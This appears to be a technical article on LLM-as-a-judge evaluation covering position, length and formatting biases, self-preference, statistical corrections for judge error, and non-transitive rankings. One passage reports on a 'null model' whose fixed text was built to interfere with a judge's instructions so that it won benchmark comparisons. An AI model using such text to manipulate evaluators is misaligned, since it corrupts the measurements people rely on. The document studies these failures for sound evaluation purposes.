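Showing each pair in both orders cancels position bias, but verdicts flip with the order more often when the choice is hard. The median share that flipped was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, whose questions are harder and have objectively correct answers. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise cites evidence that position bias is greatest when two responses are close in quality. Soumik found a bias of at most 0.04 in five judges, but used pairs of identical responses, for which a tie is the obvious answer.

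### Length

Longer answers tend to look more thorough. In 2024 the developers of AlpacaEval showed how much this could matter by asking one model, GPT-4 Turbo, to be concise or verbose. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% with the first instruction and 64.3% with the second. The regression behind their length-controlled win rate has this form:

log-odds of a win = model effect + length effect + prompt-difficulty effect

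Setting the length effect to zero narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6% and raised the leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. But if N's answers are longer because they include warnings that users need, the correction may remove part of that real improvement along with the length bias.

A cruder exploit worked even with length control. Later in 2024 Zheng, Pang and colleagues, in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, built a "null model" that returned the same text whatever the prompt. It had a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and also scored highly on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. They designed the text to interfere with the judge's instructions, so that the judge misread what it was comparing. Anyone who read a few of the answers would have noticed that they were useless. Benchmarks have since moved to newer judges, so the same text might score badly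 today, but the result showed that a model could get a very high win rate without giving a single useful answer.

Evidence on current judges is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, at most 0.01 for any of the 21 judges. Soumik tested length more directly by padding answers to about 2.8 times their original length without adding content. If ties count as half wins, his results convert to these win rates for the padded answer:

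| Judge | Win rate of the padded answer |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% |

All five judges were also among the 21 in Norman and colleagues' study. The two results are compatible because a correlation across ordinary answers does not control for quality. A judge could like padding and still show no correlation if the longer answers were slightly worse. Soumik's test is better evidence of bias, though it used only 50 pairs. When he instead cut answers short, so that the longer one was more complete, the judges chose the longer one 88–100% of the time.

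### Formatting

In four of Soumik's five LLM judges, the preference for markdown was stronger than the effect of padding. On the 30 pairs that people also compared, four of the judges chose markdown 73–97% of the time, while people chose it 57% of the time.

GPT-4o was the exception, at 53%, but other evidence suggests that presentation affects it too. In a preprint by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University, reported in EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026), recasting an answer as a comprehensive list reversed GPT-4o's choice in 39.4% of cases, and changing the length did so in 36.6%. A judge with little average preference for lists can still reverse many verdicts if a list helps some answers and hurts others.

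Better instructions reduce these problems for some judges. Soumik had each judge score the answers on five criteria, reason step by step, and repeat the comparison with the order swapped. Agreement with human verdicts rose by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were small and not significant. The best combination agreed with people only 71% of the time.

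### Five judges on the same 4,000 votes

If a team has no human labels, it can repeat the comparison with a judge from another company. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) tested how much this helps. They took 4,000 Arena battles from 2025 in which the voter had picked a winner. The battles involved nine models and covered 33 of the 36 possible pairs. Five LLM judges from three companies compared the answers in both orders, and Han and Kim recorded a tie if a judge's choice changed with the order. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis.

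Kendall's τ measures how closely each judge's ranking of the nine models agrees with the ranking from the human votes. It is the share of model pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Judge | κ with individual votes | τ with the human ranking | Pairs in the opposite order, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
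| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |
| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 4 |

Han and Kim predicted that LLM judges would disagree with many individual votes but still rank the models much as people did, with a median τ above 0.8. The median was 0.67. The κ values are low partly because the judges called ties in 12–22% of battles. No voter in the sample had called a tie, so each tie counted as a disagreement.

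The human votes significantly favoured one model in 23 of the pairs. Haiku and Flash-Lite each matched the voters on 22 of these pairs and differed on the same one, so checking one against the other added nothing. Luna reached a significant result on 14 pairs but matched the voters on only seven. Requiring Haiku or Flash-Lite to confirm Luna's results left eight results, seven of which matched the voters, but it also left the other 15 pairs without a result.

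A second judge can therefore expose an unreliable one, but agreement between two judges does not prove them right. Without human votes, a team that saw Haiku and Luna agree could not know that one of them was usually poor at predicting voters' preferences.

With 25 verdicts per pair, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably picked the voters' winner on 22 of the 23 pairs, while human votes needed samples of 50 or more on eight pairs. Even with the largest samples, Luna failed to pick the winner reliably on 16 pairs, Opus on eight and Sonnet on six, because their win rates for the voters' winner were below 50% or too close to it.

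The judges also tended to disagree with the same votes. In battles where Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all picked a winner, all three opposed the voter 15.8% of the time. That would have happened only 3.5% of the time if their disagreements had been independent. The judges may share a bias, but each battle had only one vote, and three good judges would also all disagree with a voter who misclicked or had unusual tastes.

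The study has other limits. Rankings of nine models are coarse, and random errors alone could have produced each judge's τ. The benefit of a second judge depended entirely on Luna, which ran with its reasoning turned off, so that setting may explain the result rather than the model itself. Han and Kim also dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing some results, and they describe the reasons as logistical. The evidence that judges can rank the same models very differently is stronger than the evidence for the order of the judges.

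### Self-preference

A judge's tendency to favour its own answers could explain some of these differences. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models such as GPT-4 could distinguish their own writing from other texts with better than chance accuracy. When they trained models to recognise their own writing better, self-preference increased in proportion. But judges may favour their own answers even without recognising them. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes evidence that judges favour any text with low perplexity, meaning text that the judge finds predictable. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for that model, and answers from related models might too.

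Arena's *Self-Preference of AI Judges*, published in September 2026, found that LLM judges choose their own responses 70% more often, in relative terms, than people choose them. If voters chose a model's answer 40% of the time, for example, the model itself would choose it 68% of the time. Han and Kim report that twelve models judged 1,460 English battles, and that most also favoured models from their own family. The judges agreed with one another far more than with the voters. Even when all twelve chose the same response, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

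The mismatch alone does not show who was wrong, because the twelve judges may share a bias, one person's vote may be very noisy, or the judges may have detected errors that the voter missed. In the three-day repeat test, a judge that always picked a person's settled preference would have matched a single verdict from that person about 80% of the time. This suggests that noise is not the whole explanation, but the test used different tasks, and Arena's voters may be less consistent.

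Han and Kim's own figures also show why "self-preference" may be too simple a label. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 gave Anthropic's models a win rate about 10 points higher than voters did, but it also favoured Google's by 8 points. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 favoured Google's models slightly more than Anthropic's. Anthropic's Haiku marked Anthropic's models down by 10 points, while OpenAI's Luna favoured Anthropic's models by 25. Some judges probably like a style that their own company's models happen to share.

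A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using maths, code and factual questions with checkable answers. They looked at cases where exactly one of the two answers was correct. On maths, when Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest of their 11 judges, preferred its own answer, that answer was right about 97% of the time. The model's own answer was seldom the wrong one, but when it was, the model still chose it 86% of the time.

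The 86% may not be evidence of serious bias, because a model that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how often the judge still chose the wrong answer. The judge shows self-preference only to the extent that it chooses its own wrong answer more often than the other model's.

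Across four earlier experimental designs, this control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and only about half of the earlier results remained significant. GPT-4 was less likely to favour its own inferior news summaries than another model's. But Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own wrong answers on maths by 20 points, although this comes from just 20 problems, and Gemma 2 9B still had an excess of 23 points on AlpacaEval prompts. Roytburg and colleagues judged the AlpacaEval answers by the method of *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which takes the majority verdict of three other LLMs as the truth, and those LLMs may have biases of their own.

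Arena's comparison with voters has no such control, so favouritism may not explain all of its 70%. However, Roytburg and colleagues mostly tested older and smaller models, and the larger ones tended to retain more of the bias. For now, the safest course is to avoid any judge related to only one of the models being compared.

### When the judge also supplied the training labels

A judge can also be related to a model through the model's training data. Suppose N's team used the same LLM to label the preference pairs for training and then to judge the trained model. If the LLM prefers markdown, the labels will favour markdown, training will make N's model use more of it, and the judge will reward that. N's model could reach a 54% win rate without giving better answers.

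If N's and B's models learned from the same labels, the choice of labeller gives neither a special advantage. But the method that fits the labels more closely will also pick up more of the labeller's biases, so its higher win rate could still overstate the improvement. Judging with a different model from the labeller's family may not solve this, since Arena found that most judges also favour responses from related models. More reassuringly, *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that judges trained to have different characters gave the same stories different scores, but favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly.

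The same overlap can occur with human judges. In October 2026 Arena described a method for training image generators on five million of its own votes, combined with scores against explicit criteria. One of the resulting models reached second place on Arena's text-to-image leaderboard. That is a legitimate success if the aim is to please Arena's voters, but it is weaker evidence that other people would prefer the model's images.

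N's team should therefore use a judge that had no part in training, and have people compare some of the same responses. N's win rate might be 54% with the LLM that labelled its training data but 46% with people. If the human sample was large enough, noise in the human verdicts could not explain that reversal. N may have learned to match the LLM's preferences, or the LLM may have detected errors that people missed. Checking the disputed answers for factual mistakes would help distinguish these explanations.

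## Correcting a win rate for judge error

The team behind N can have people judge some of the pairs that an LLM judge has already judged, then measure how often the LLM disagrees with them and which model its disagreements favour. The team can then estimate the win rate people would have given N on all the prompts, without paying them to judge every pair. The standard correction dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen worked out how to estimate the prevalence of a disease from the results of an imperfect screening test.

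### How judge errors move the result

Start with N's decisive-only win rate of 54.5% (240 of 440), which leaves ties aside. Let w be the share of pairs in which people prefer N's answer. When people prefer N, the judge also picks N with probability s. When people prefer B, it also picks B with probability t. An "error" here is any disagreement with people. The judge's votes for N come partly from pairs where people prefer N too, and partly from pairs where people prefer B and the judge errs:

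observed win rate = s·w + (1 − t)(1 − w)

Solving for w gives

w = (observed win rate + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

The same 54.5% can then imply very different human win rates:

| s | t | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 57.6% |
| 0.85 | 0.75 | 49.2% |
| 0.75 | 0.85 | 65.9% |

All three judges would agree with people on about 80% of pairs. In the second row, though, people slightly prefer B. Rewriting the formula in terms of margins shows why:

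observed margin = (s + t − 1) × human margin + (s − t) / 2

The first term shrinks the margin. With s and t both at 0.80, a human margin of 7.6 points becomes 4.5, and the model people prefer still wins. The second term is zero when the two error rates are equal. With s at 0.85 and t at 0.75, it adds 5 points to N's win rate regardless of which model people prefer, which is enough to turn a narrow loss into an apparent win.

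Neither term depends on the number of prompts. With 50,000 prompts, the team would get a very narrow interval around 54.5%, but people would still prefer B.

A judge's overall agreement rate with people, which papers usually quote in its defence, is not enough to correct a win rate. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proved that if a judge agrees with people at a rate r, its bias can be as large as 1 − r in either direction. At 80% agreement, N's judged win rate of 54.5% is compatible with any human win rate from 34.5% to 74.5%. The extremes occur when all the judge's errors favour the same model.

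### Measuring the error rates

To estimate s and t, the team needs a calibration set, a sample of comparisons labelled by both people and the judge. Suppose it has 200 such pairs, drawn from the same source as its other prompts, with these results:

| | Judge picks N | Judge picks B |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer N | 85 | 15 |
| People prefer B | 25 | 75 |

Then s = 0.85 and t = 0.75, so the corrected win rate is 49.2%.

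*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for a judge that marks single answers correct or incorrect. The paper also applies it to pairs of answers, using Arena votes, by replacing "correct" with "people prefer N's answer". This changes what the error rates mean. A judge that wrongly accepts many single answers may just be lenient, but errors that mostly favour N reflect a bias towards something particular to N's answers, so s and t describe the judge and this pair of models together.

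Because s and t are themselves estimates, the corrected win rate is less certain than the raw one. Writing p for the observed win rate, n for the number of judged pairs, and m_N and m_B for the numbers of calibration pairs in which people preferred each model, the standard error is approximately

SE = √( p(1 − p)/n + w²·s(1 − s)/m_N + (1 − w)²·t(1 − t)/m_B ) / (s + t − 1)

The correction raises N's standard error from 2.4 to 6.1 points, giving a 95% interval of 37% to 61%. Dividing by 0.6 would have raised the standard error to 4.0 points even if the team had known s and t exactly. Uncertainty about s and t accounts for the rest of the increase. Unlimited verdicts from the judge would only reduce the standard error to 4.7 points.

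The team could have gotten a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge and using only the human labels. People preferred N in 100 of the 200 calibration pairs, which gives a win rate of 50% with a standard error of only 3.5 points. Lee and colleagues found that, in a close contest with equal error rates, the corrected judge is more precise than the human labels alone only if it matches people at least 85% of the time. They tested seven judges on Arena comparisons involving Alpaca-13B, an early open model. None was accurate enough, although the stronger ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came close. On AlpacaEval, where the judges agreed with people more, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

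Correcting a good judge's win rates can also make them worse. Lee and colleagues used part of a set of human votes on six models from 2023 for calibration. Over 100 random splits of the votes, they checked how often the judge's win rates put all six models in the same order as the human votes.

| Judge | Share of votes used for calibration | Correct order, raw | Correct order, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
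| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1 had little bias to remove, so correcting with a small calibration set mostly added noise. These six models were also far apart, with human win rates from 21% to 85%. N and B are much closer, and a correction this noisy would often rank them in the wrong order.

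Ties complicate the formula because three possible verdicts require a three-by-three table, which has six separate error rates instead of two. If people call a tie in 12% of pairs, 200 labelled pairs contain about 24 human ties, too few for the team to estimate precisely how often the judge gives each verdict on them.

### Error rates borrowed from another model

The error-rate formula allows the calibration set to have a different human win rate from the pairs under test, as long as s and t are the same for both. Researchers can therefore measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every new model only if s and t stay the same across those models.

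Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this shortcut on questions from MMLU-Pro, whose answer key shows which model is really better. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote out their reasoning. LLM judges read it with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct one. On biology, Gemma was ahead by 4.8 points. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma's lead were:

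| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 points | −17 to −8 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | −33.0 points | −49 to −19 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −0.2 points | −64 to +53 |

Correcting Gemma's score with Qwen's error rates made an already wrong estimate much worse, and the interval did not reflect the added error. The judge had accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, so Qwen's rates did not apply to Gemma. The same kind of reversal occurred with a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, where the estimate was −22 points.

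Youden's J, defined as s + t − 1, helps explain the size of the failure. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The correction divides by J, so any mismatch in the error rates has a larger effect when J is small. For Mistral Large on Gemma's biology answers, J was 0.09, hardly better than guessing.

This case is probably harsher than most, because the judge assessed the reasoning while the answer key recorded only the final answer. A model that reached right answers by poor reasoning would make the judge appear less accurate than it was. But the correction with borrowed rates also went wrong on the maths questions, where J was between 0.40 and 0.67. The true gap between the two models was only 0.3 points, yet the correction put Gemma significantly behind under both judges. The obvious check would not have caught the problem, because the confidence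 intervals for the difference in J between the models included zero.

Fiedler studied judgments of single answers, but the same formula applies to win rates. If N's team had measured s = t = 0.80 on an older pair of models, it would have reported a win rate of 57.6% when the correct figure was 49.2%. A similar mistake is possible with AlpacaEval, which compares every model with the same fixed model. The judge's error rates in those comparisons can differ between two models trained by different methods, and applying the same correction to both would then create a false gap between them.

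### Prediction-powered inference

A second approach doesn't need s and t at all. Prediction-powered inference, introduced in 2023, uses the judge everywhere and corrects its average error:

1. The judge compares all the pairs, and the team calculates the win rate.
2. People label a random sample of pairs from the same source, which the judge also labels.
3. The team subtracts people's win rate on that sample from the judge's. The difference is the judge's average error.
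4. It subtracts that error from the win rate in step 1.

In the calibration set above, the judge picked N in 110 of the 200 pairs (55%) and people preferred N in 100 (50%). The average error is 5 points, so N's corrected win rate is 54.5 − 5 = 49.5%. The method works just as well when wins, ties and losses are scored 1, ½ and 0, so the team can keep its ties.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight, λ, according to how well its verdicts track people's:

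corrected win rate = people's win rate on the sample + λ × (judge's win rate on the other pairs − judge's win rate on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the basic method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. The best weight for N's data is about 0.42, which gives 50 + 0.42 × (54.5 − 55) = 49.8%. The table compares the options on the same 440 judge verdicts and 200 human labels.

| Method | N's win rate | Standard error | 95% interval |
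|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, uncorrected | 54.5% | 2.4 points | 50–59% |
| Error-rate formula | 49.2% | 6.1 points | 37–61% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 49.5% | 3.9 points | 42–57% |
| Human labels alone | 50.0% | 3.5 points | 43–57% |
| PPI++ | 49.8% | 3.1 points | 44–56% |

The uncorrected result has the narrowest interval only because it leaves out the judge's bias. Of the other four, PPI++ is the most precise, though only slightly more precise than the human labels alone. Part of this ranking holds beyond this example. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large samples, even the basic form of prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than the error-rate formula.

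The method requires people to label a random sample of the same comparisons. If the team has them label only the pairs it finds interesting, or reuses labels from other models, the judge's average error on the labeled pairs may differ from its average error on the rest. Even with a random sample, the method can be inaccurate when the judge is very poor. On Fiedler's biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead under both judges, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8.

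*Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) was an early application to model rankings. It ranked 12 models from 6,336 Arena comparisons, first with human votes and then with GPT-4's verdicts. Seven models, including the top two, had a different most likely rank under GPT-4's verdicts than under the human votes. Adding human votes on 990 of the comparisons to GPT-4's verdicts reduced that number to three. Combining human votes with verdicts from GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus also gave better rankings than the 990 votes alone, but combining them with verdicts from the weaker GPT-3.5 did not.

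Sood proposes a version that also uses how strongly the judge prefers an answer. The team uses the labelled pairs to estimate how likely each score difference is to mean a real win, then averages those probabilities over all the pairs. In his data, GPT-5's labels favoured the first response 77% of the time when the judge scored it higher, 53% when the scores were equal and 29% when the judge scored it lower. A win rate corrected with those labels would reflect GPT-5's preferences instead of people's. Sood also didn't test whether the finished method recovers a known win rate.

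### How many human labels a judge can save

The gain from PPI++ in the table was modest, and Dorner and colleagues proved that no cleverer method would have done much better. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. With unlimited judge verdicts, an unbiased method can make each human label worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. In N's calibration set ρ is 0.60, so the 200 human labels can never be worth more than about 314.

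Their best-known result follows from this bound. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it is evaluating, ρ² is at most one half, and using the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half. A natural example is an older model that is right 85% of the time grading a new model that answers 90% of questions correctly. The proof assumes right-or-wrong verdicts, human labels on a random sample, and a method that treats the judge as a black box.

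A close pairwise contest doesn't usually meet the accuracy condition. The model's score is then its win rate, about 54% for N, and a judge that agrees with people 80% of the time is well above that. The limit of two therefore doesn't apply automatically, but the general bound does. For two evenly matched models and a judge with equal error rates, it gives:

| Judge's agreement with people | Most that one human label can be worth |
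|---|---|
| 70% | 1.2 labels |
| 80% | 1.6 labels |
| 85% | 2.0 labels |
| 90% | 2.8 labels |
| 95% | 5.3 labels |

Dorner and colleagues found that with GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the bound stayed below two for all six models. Larger savings are possible where judging is much easier than doing the task, or where there is enough data to train a specialised judge. On open-ended chat, current judges seldom agree with people closely enough to allow such savings.

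Because human labels are expensive, a team may try to correct a known judge bias, such as a preference for long answers, without them. But without some human labels, the team cannot know whether the correction will help or do harm. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), the correction helped on a test set where human labels did not favor the same presentation as the judge. It did harm on a set of summaries, where length correlated at 0.79 with the human quality score. On a third set, whose reference ranking also favored detail, the share of the two best answers that the judge recovered fell from 58% to 52%.

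### What to report about a judge

Fiedler ends with a checklist for papers that use LLM judges. Adapted to win rates, and with the human side added, it comes to this:

- the raw win rate, the corrected one, and the method of correction
- how many calibration pairs there were, how the team chose them, who labelled them, and how many people saw each pair
- the full table of human verdicts against judge verdicts, including ties, since an agreement rate hides which model the errors favour
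- s, t and J, with confidence intervals
- whether the error rates come from the models under comparison, and if not, what evidence there is that they carry over
- an interval that includes the uncertainty from the calibration set as well as from the prompts

Fiedler advises authors to weaken their claim if J is low or the error rates differ between models. Trying several corrections and publishing the most favourable would bring back the problem of testing many measures at once.

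### Human mistakes remain

All these methods treat the human verdict as correct. Suppose that in 10 of the 200 calibration pairs, N's answer contained a wrong drug dose. The judge picked B because of the error, but the raters preferred N's more confident answer. Basic prediction-powered inference would count those 10 verdicts as judge errors and add 5 points to N's win rate.

Inconsistent raters cause a subtler problem. As in the earlier example, their errors can shrink a settled preference of 60% for N to a measured 56%. A judge that always picked the settled preference would report 60%, and the correction would lower that to 56%. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that people agree or have a rule for resolving disagreements. Having several people label each calibration pair would help separate judge bias from voter noise, which was not possible with the single votes in Han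 and Kim's study.

Because a calibration set is small, the team can also use better raters, such as pharmacists with time to look up the dose. The corrected win rate then estimates what those pharmacists would prefer, so any errors they miss still affect it.

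## Non-transitive results and the choice of comparison model

Correcting for the judge's errors makes a win rate more accurate, but the figure still describes only one pair of models. If N's model beats B's, and B's model beat an older model last year, the team can't conclude that N's model also beats the older one, even if every verdict was right.

### How a cycle arises without any errors

Imagine three models that answer three kinds of prompt in equal numbers, and a judge that always picks the better answer.

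| Kind of prompt | Best answer | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | A | B | C |
| Medical questions | B | C | A |
| Stories | C | A | B |

A beats B on coding and stories, B beats C on coding and medical questions, and C beats A on medical questions and stories. Each winner's overall win rate is 67%, so the results form a cycle, and no model is the best of the three.

This is Condorcet's paradox, with kinds of prompt in place of voters. In the eighteenth century, Condorcet showed that majority votes can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, even when every voter has a consistent ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces the observation to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century work on church elections.

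The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a cycle because it gives each model the same strength against every opponent. A 67% win rate means odds of 2 to 1, and under Bradley–Terry the odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B and B beats C at 2 to 1, A should beat C at 4 to 1, or 80% of the time. In the example, however, A beats C 33% of the time. When fitted to all three results, Bradley–Terry gives the models equal scores and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair.

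Ameli and colleagues describe a more general requirement, strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A's win rate against C must be at least as high as the higher of those two rates. A cycle violates this requirement, as do milder patterns.

The cycle also depends on the mix of prompts. If more than half were about coding, A would beat both other models.

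### Cycles on AlpacaEval

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for non-transitive results among 20 models on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. Their judge compared each pair of answers four times, twice in each order, and they averaged the probabilities it gave that one answer was better. They then examined four trios of models, using GPT-4 Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as judges. The table shows the share of prompts on which the three pairwise verdicts contradicted one another.

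| Trio | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| All three far apart | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Top two close | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| Bottom two close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| All three close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

Most of these contradictions involved ties rather than full cycles. Xu and colleagues counted an average probability between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, so the table includes cases where A tied with B, B tied with C, and A beat C. Without the tie rule, the rates fell to 0.2–2.9% for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.2–2.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

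Position bias played a large part in these contradictions. On 217 prompts, all three of GPT-4 Turbo's preferences among the trio of close models stayed the same when the order of the responses was switched. Only one of those prompts produced a contradiction, while the other 588 produced 67. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is not the only cause, but one case is weak evidence for that. Their test of step-by-step reasoning is better evidence, because it made the judge less sensitive to order, yet contradictions rose from 68 to 153.

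When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts over all the prompts, none of the 1,140 possible trios of models formed a cycle. A cycle did appear when they used one randomly chosen verdict per prompt instead of four. Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. This cycle was probably noise, since it disappeared with all four verdicts.

Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models by their win rates against a single comparison model, using each of the 20 in turn as the comparison. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout, and any two rankings agreed on 61% of positions on average. Sampling error would cause some of these changes in rank among closely matched models even if the judge were perfectly transitive.

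### Round-robin and SWIM tournaments

To address non-transitivity, Xu and colleagues use a round-robin tournament, which compares every model with every other and converts the results into scores with a Bradley–Terry model. This makes the ranking less dependent on one opponent, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of models.

They also propose a design that needs fewer matches, called SWIM (Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking) after the Swiss system used in chess tournaments. The program first matches a new model with a randomly chosen ranked model. It then estimates the new model's score, matches it with the model whose score is closest, updates the estimate, and repeats. Adding a model to a ranking of M models takes only about log₂ M matches. The table gives the cost of each design on AlpacaEval with four judge calls per prompt.

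| Design | Matches to rank 20 models | Judge calls | Matches to add another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed comparison model | 19 | 61,180 | 1 |
| SWIM | 65 | 209,300 | 5 |
| Round-robin | 190 | 611,800 | 20 |

With length control, the round-robin raised the Kendall correlation with Arena's ranking from 0.82 to 0.86, which means it put 13 of the 190 pairs in the opposite order from Arena instead of 17. It required ten times as many judge calls. In tests without length control, SWIM performed almost as well as the round-robin.

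### Newer judges and human votes

Both of Xu and colleagues' judges are now old. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) tested six more recent ones, including GPT-5.4-mini, on 200 school texts and 200 student essays. They recorded a tie whenever a verdict flipped with the order of presentation, and found no full cycles. In 4–29% of trios, they found two ties and a win. This need not be a mistake, because a judge may be unable to distinguish A from B or B from C, yet detect the larger difference between A and C.

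Other studies do find full cycles. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 articles. When they judged coherence, 0.8–4.1% of trios formed cycles, compared with 25% for random verdicts. Depending on the judge and the criterion, 33–67% of articles had at least one cycle, but eight summaries make 56 trios, and one cycle among them is enough for an article to count. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

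Differences in how close pairs are handled probably explain part of the gap between these results. A judge that must pick a winner can complete a cycle by choosing almost at random between two close responses, while Brocai and Becker's rule turns many such verdicts into ties. However, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *TrustJudge* that ties caused most of the inconsistencies they measured. Using the judge's underlying probabilities to settle unclear verdicts reduced the inconsistency rate of Llama 3.1 70B from 15.2% to 4.4%.

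Human votes depart slightly from a single ranking. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analysed 15,001 decisive Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of models. It split the pattern of wins into a part that one score per model can explain and a cyclic part that no set of scores can. The cyclic part was 4.2% of the total. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average and would rarely produce 4.2% or more (p = 0.008). The excess was largest for coding prompts. As the paper notes, pooling different prompts and voters can itself create such a pattern, as it did for A, B and C.

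A departure this small may not affect the top of a ranking. In another analysis of Arena votes, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that the selected models did not fit a total ordering, but one of them still beat all the others.

### Indirect comparison

When a benchmark uses a fixed opponent, readers have to infer how two training methods would fare against each other. Suppose N's model wins 92% of comparisons with a weak model, R, and B's model wins 90%. Bradley–Terry converts these into a prediction for a direct match:

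odds of N beating R = 0.92 / 0.08 = 11.5

odds of B beating R = 0.90 / 0.10 = 9

odds of N beating B = 11.5 / 9 = 1.28

P(N beats B) = 1.28 / (1 + 1.28) = 56%

The true figure could easily be below 50%. Suppose the results on 100 prompts were as follows.

| Prompts | Result against R | N against B |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | N and B both win | N wins 36, B wins 54 |
| 2 | Only N wins | N wins 2 |
| 8 | N and B both lose | N wins 4, B wins 4 |

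N's model would beat R 92 times and B's would beat R 90 times, but N's would beat B's only 42 times. N's method might have removed a few terrible answers while making the ordinary ones slightly worse. A comparison with a weak model shows the improvement but not the decline, because a slightly worse answer still beats R's.

The results violate strong stochastic transitivity, because B's model beats N's directly but has a lower win rate against R. They don't form a cycle, since both models beat R. Without the Bradley–Terry assumption, win rates of 92% for N's model and 90% for B's against R are compatible with N's model winning anywhere from 2% to 100% of direct comparisons with B's, even if the judge ranks the three answers consistently on every prompt.

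The DPO results described earlier provide a test. Given win rates of 61% for DPO and 57% for PPO against human-written summaries, Bradley–Terry predicts that DPO would beat PPO 54% of the time. In direct comparisons, DPO won between 47% and 58% of the time, depending on the judge and its instructions. The indirect prediction was reasonable, but it could not determine which method GPT-4 would favour.

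An indirect estimate is also less precise than a direct one. With 500 prompts in each match and independent errors, the 95% interval for the predicted 56% runs from 45% to 66%. If a direct match on 500 prompts gave 56%, the interval would run from about 52% to 60%.

### Opponents that are too weak or too strong

The Bradley–Terry prediction becomes less precise as the models' win rates against R approach 100%. If N's model lost 5 of 500 comparisons with R and B's lost 10, their win rates would be 99% and 98%, and the predicted win rate for N's model over B's would be 67%. If they had lost 7 and 8 instead, it would be 53%. The prediction depends mostly on these few losses and hardly at all on the 485 or so prompts on which both models beat R.

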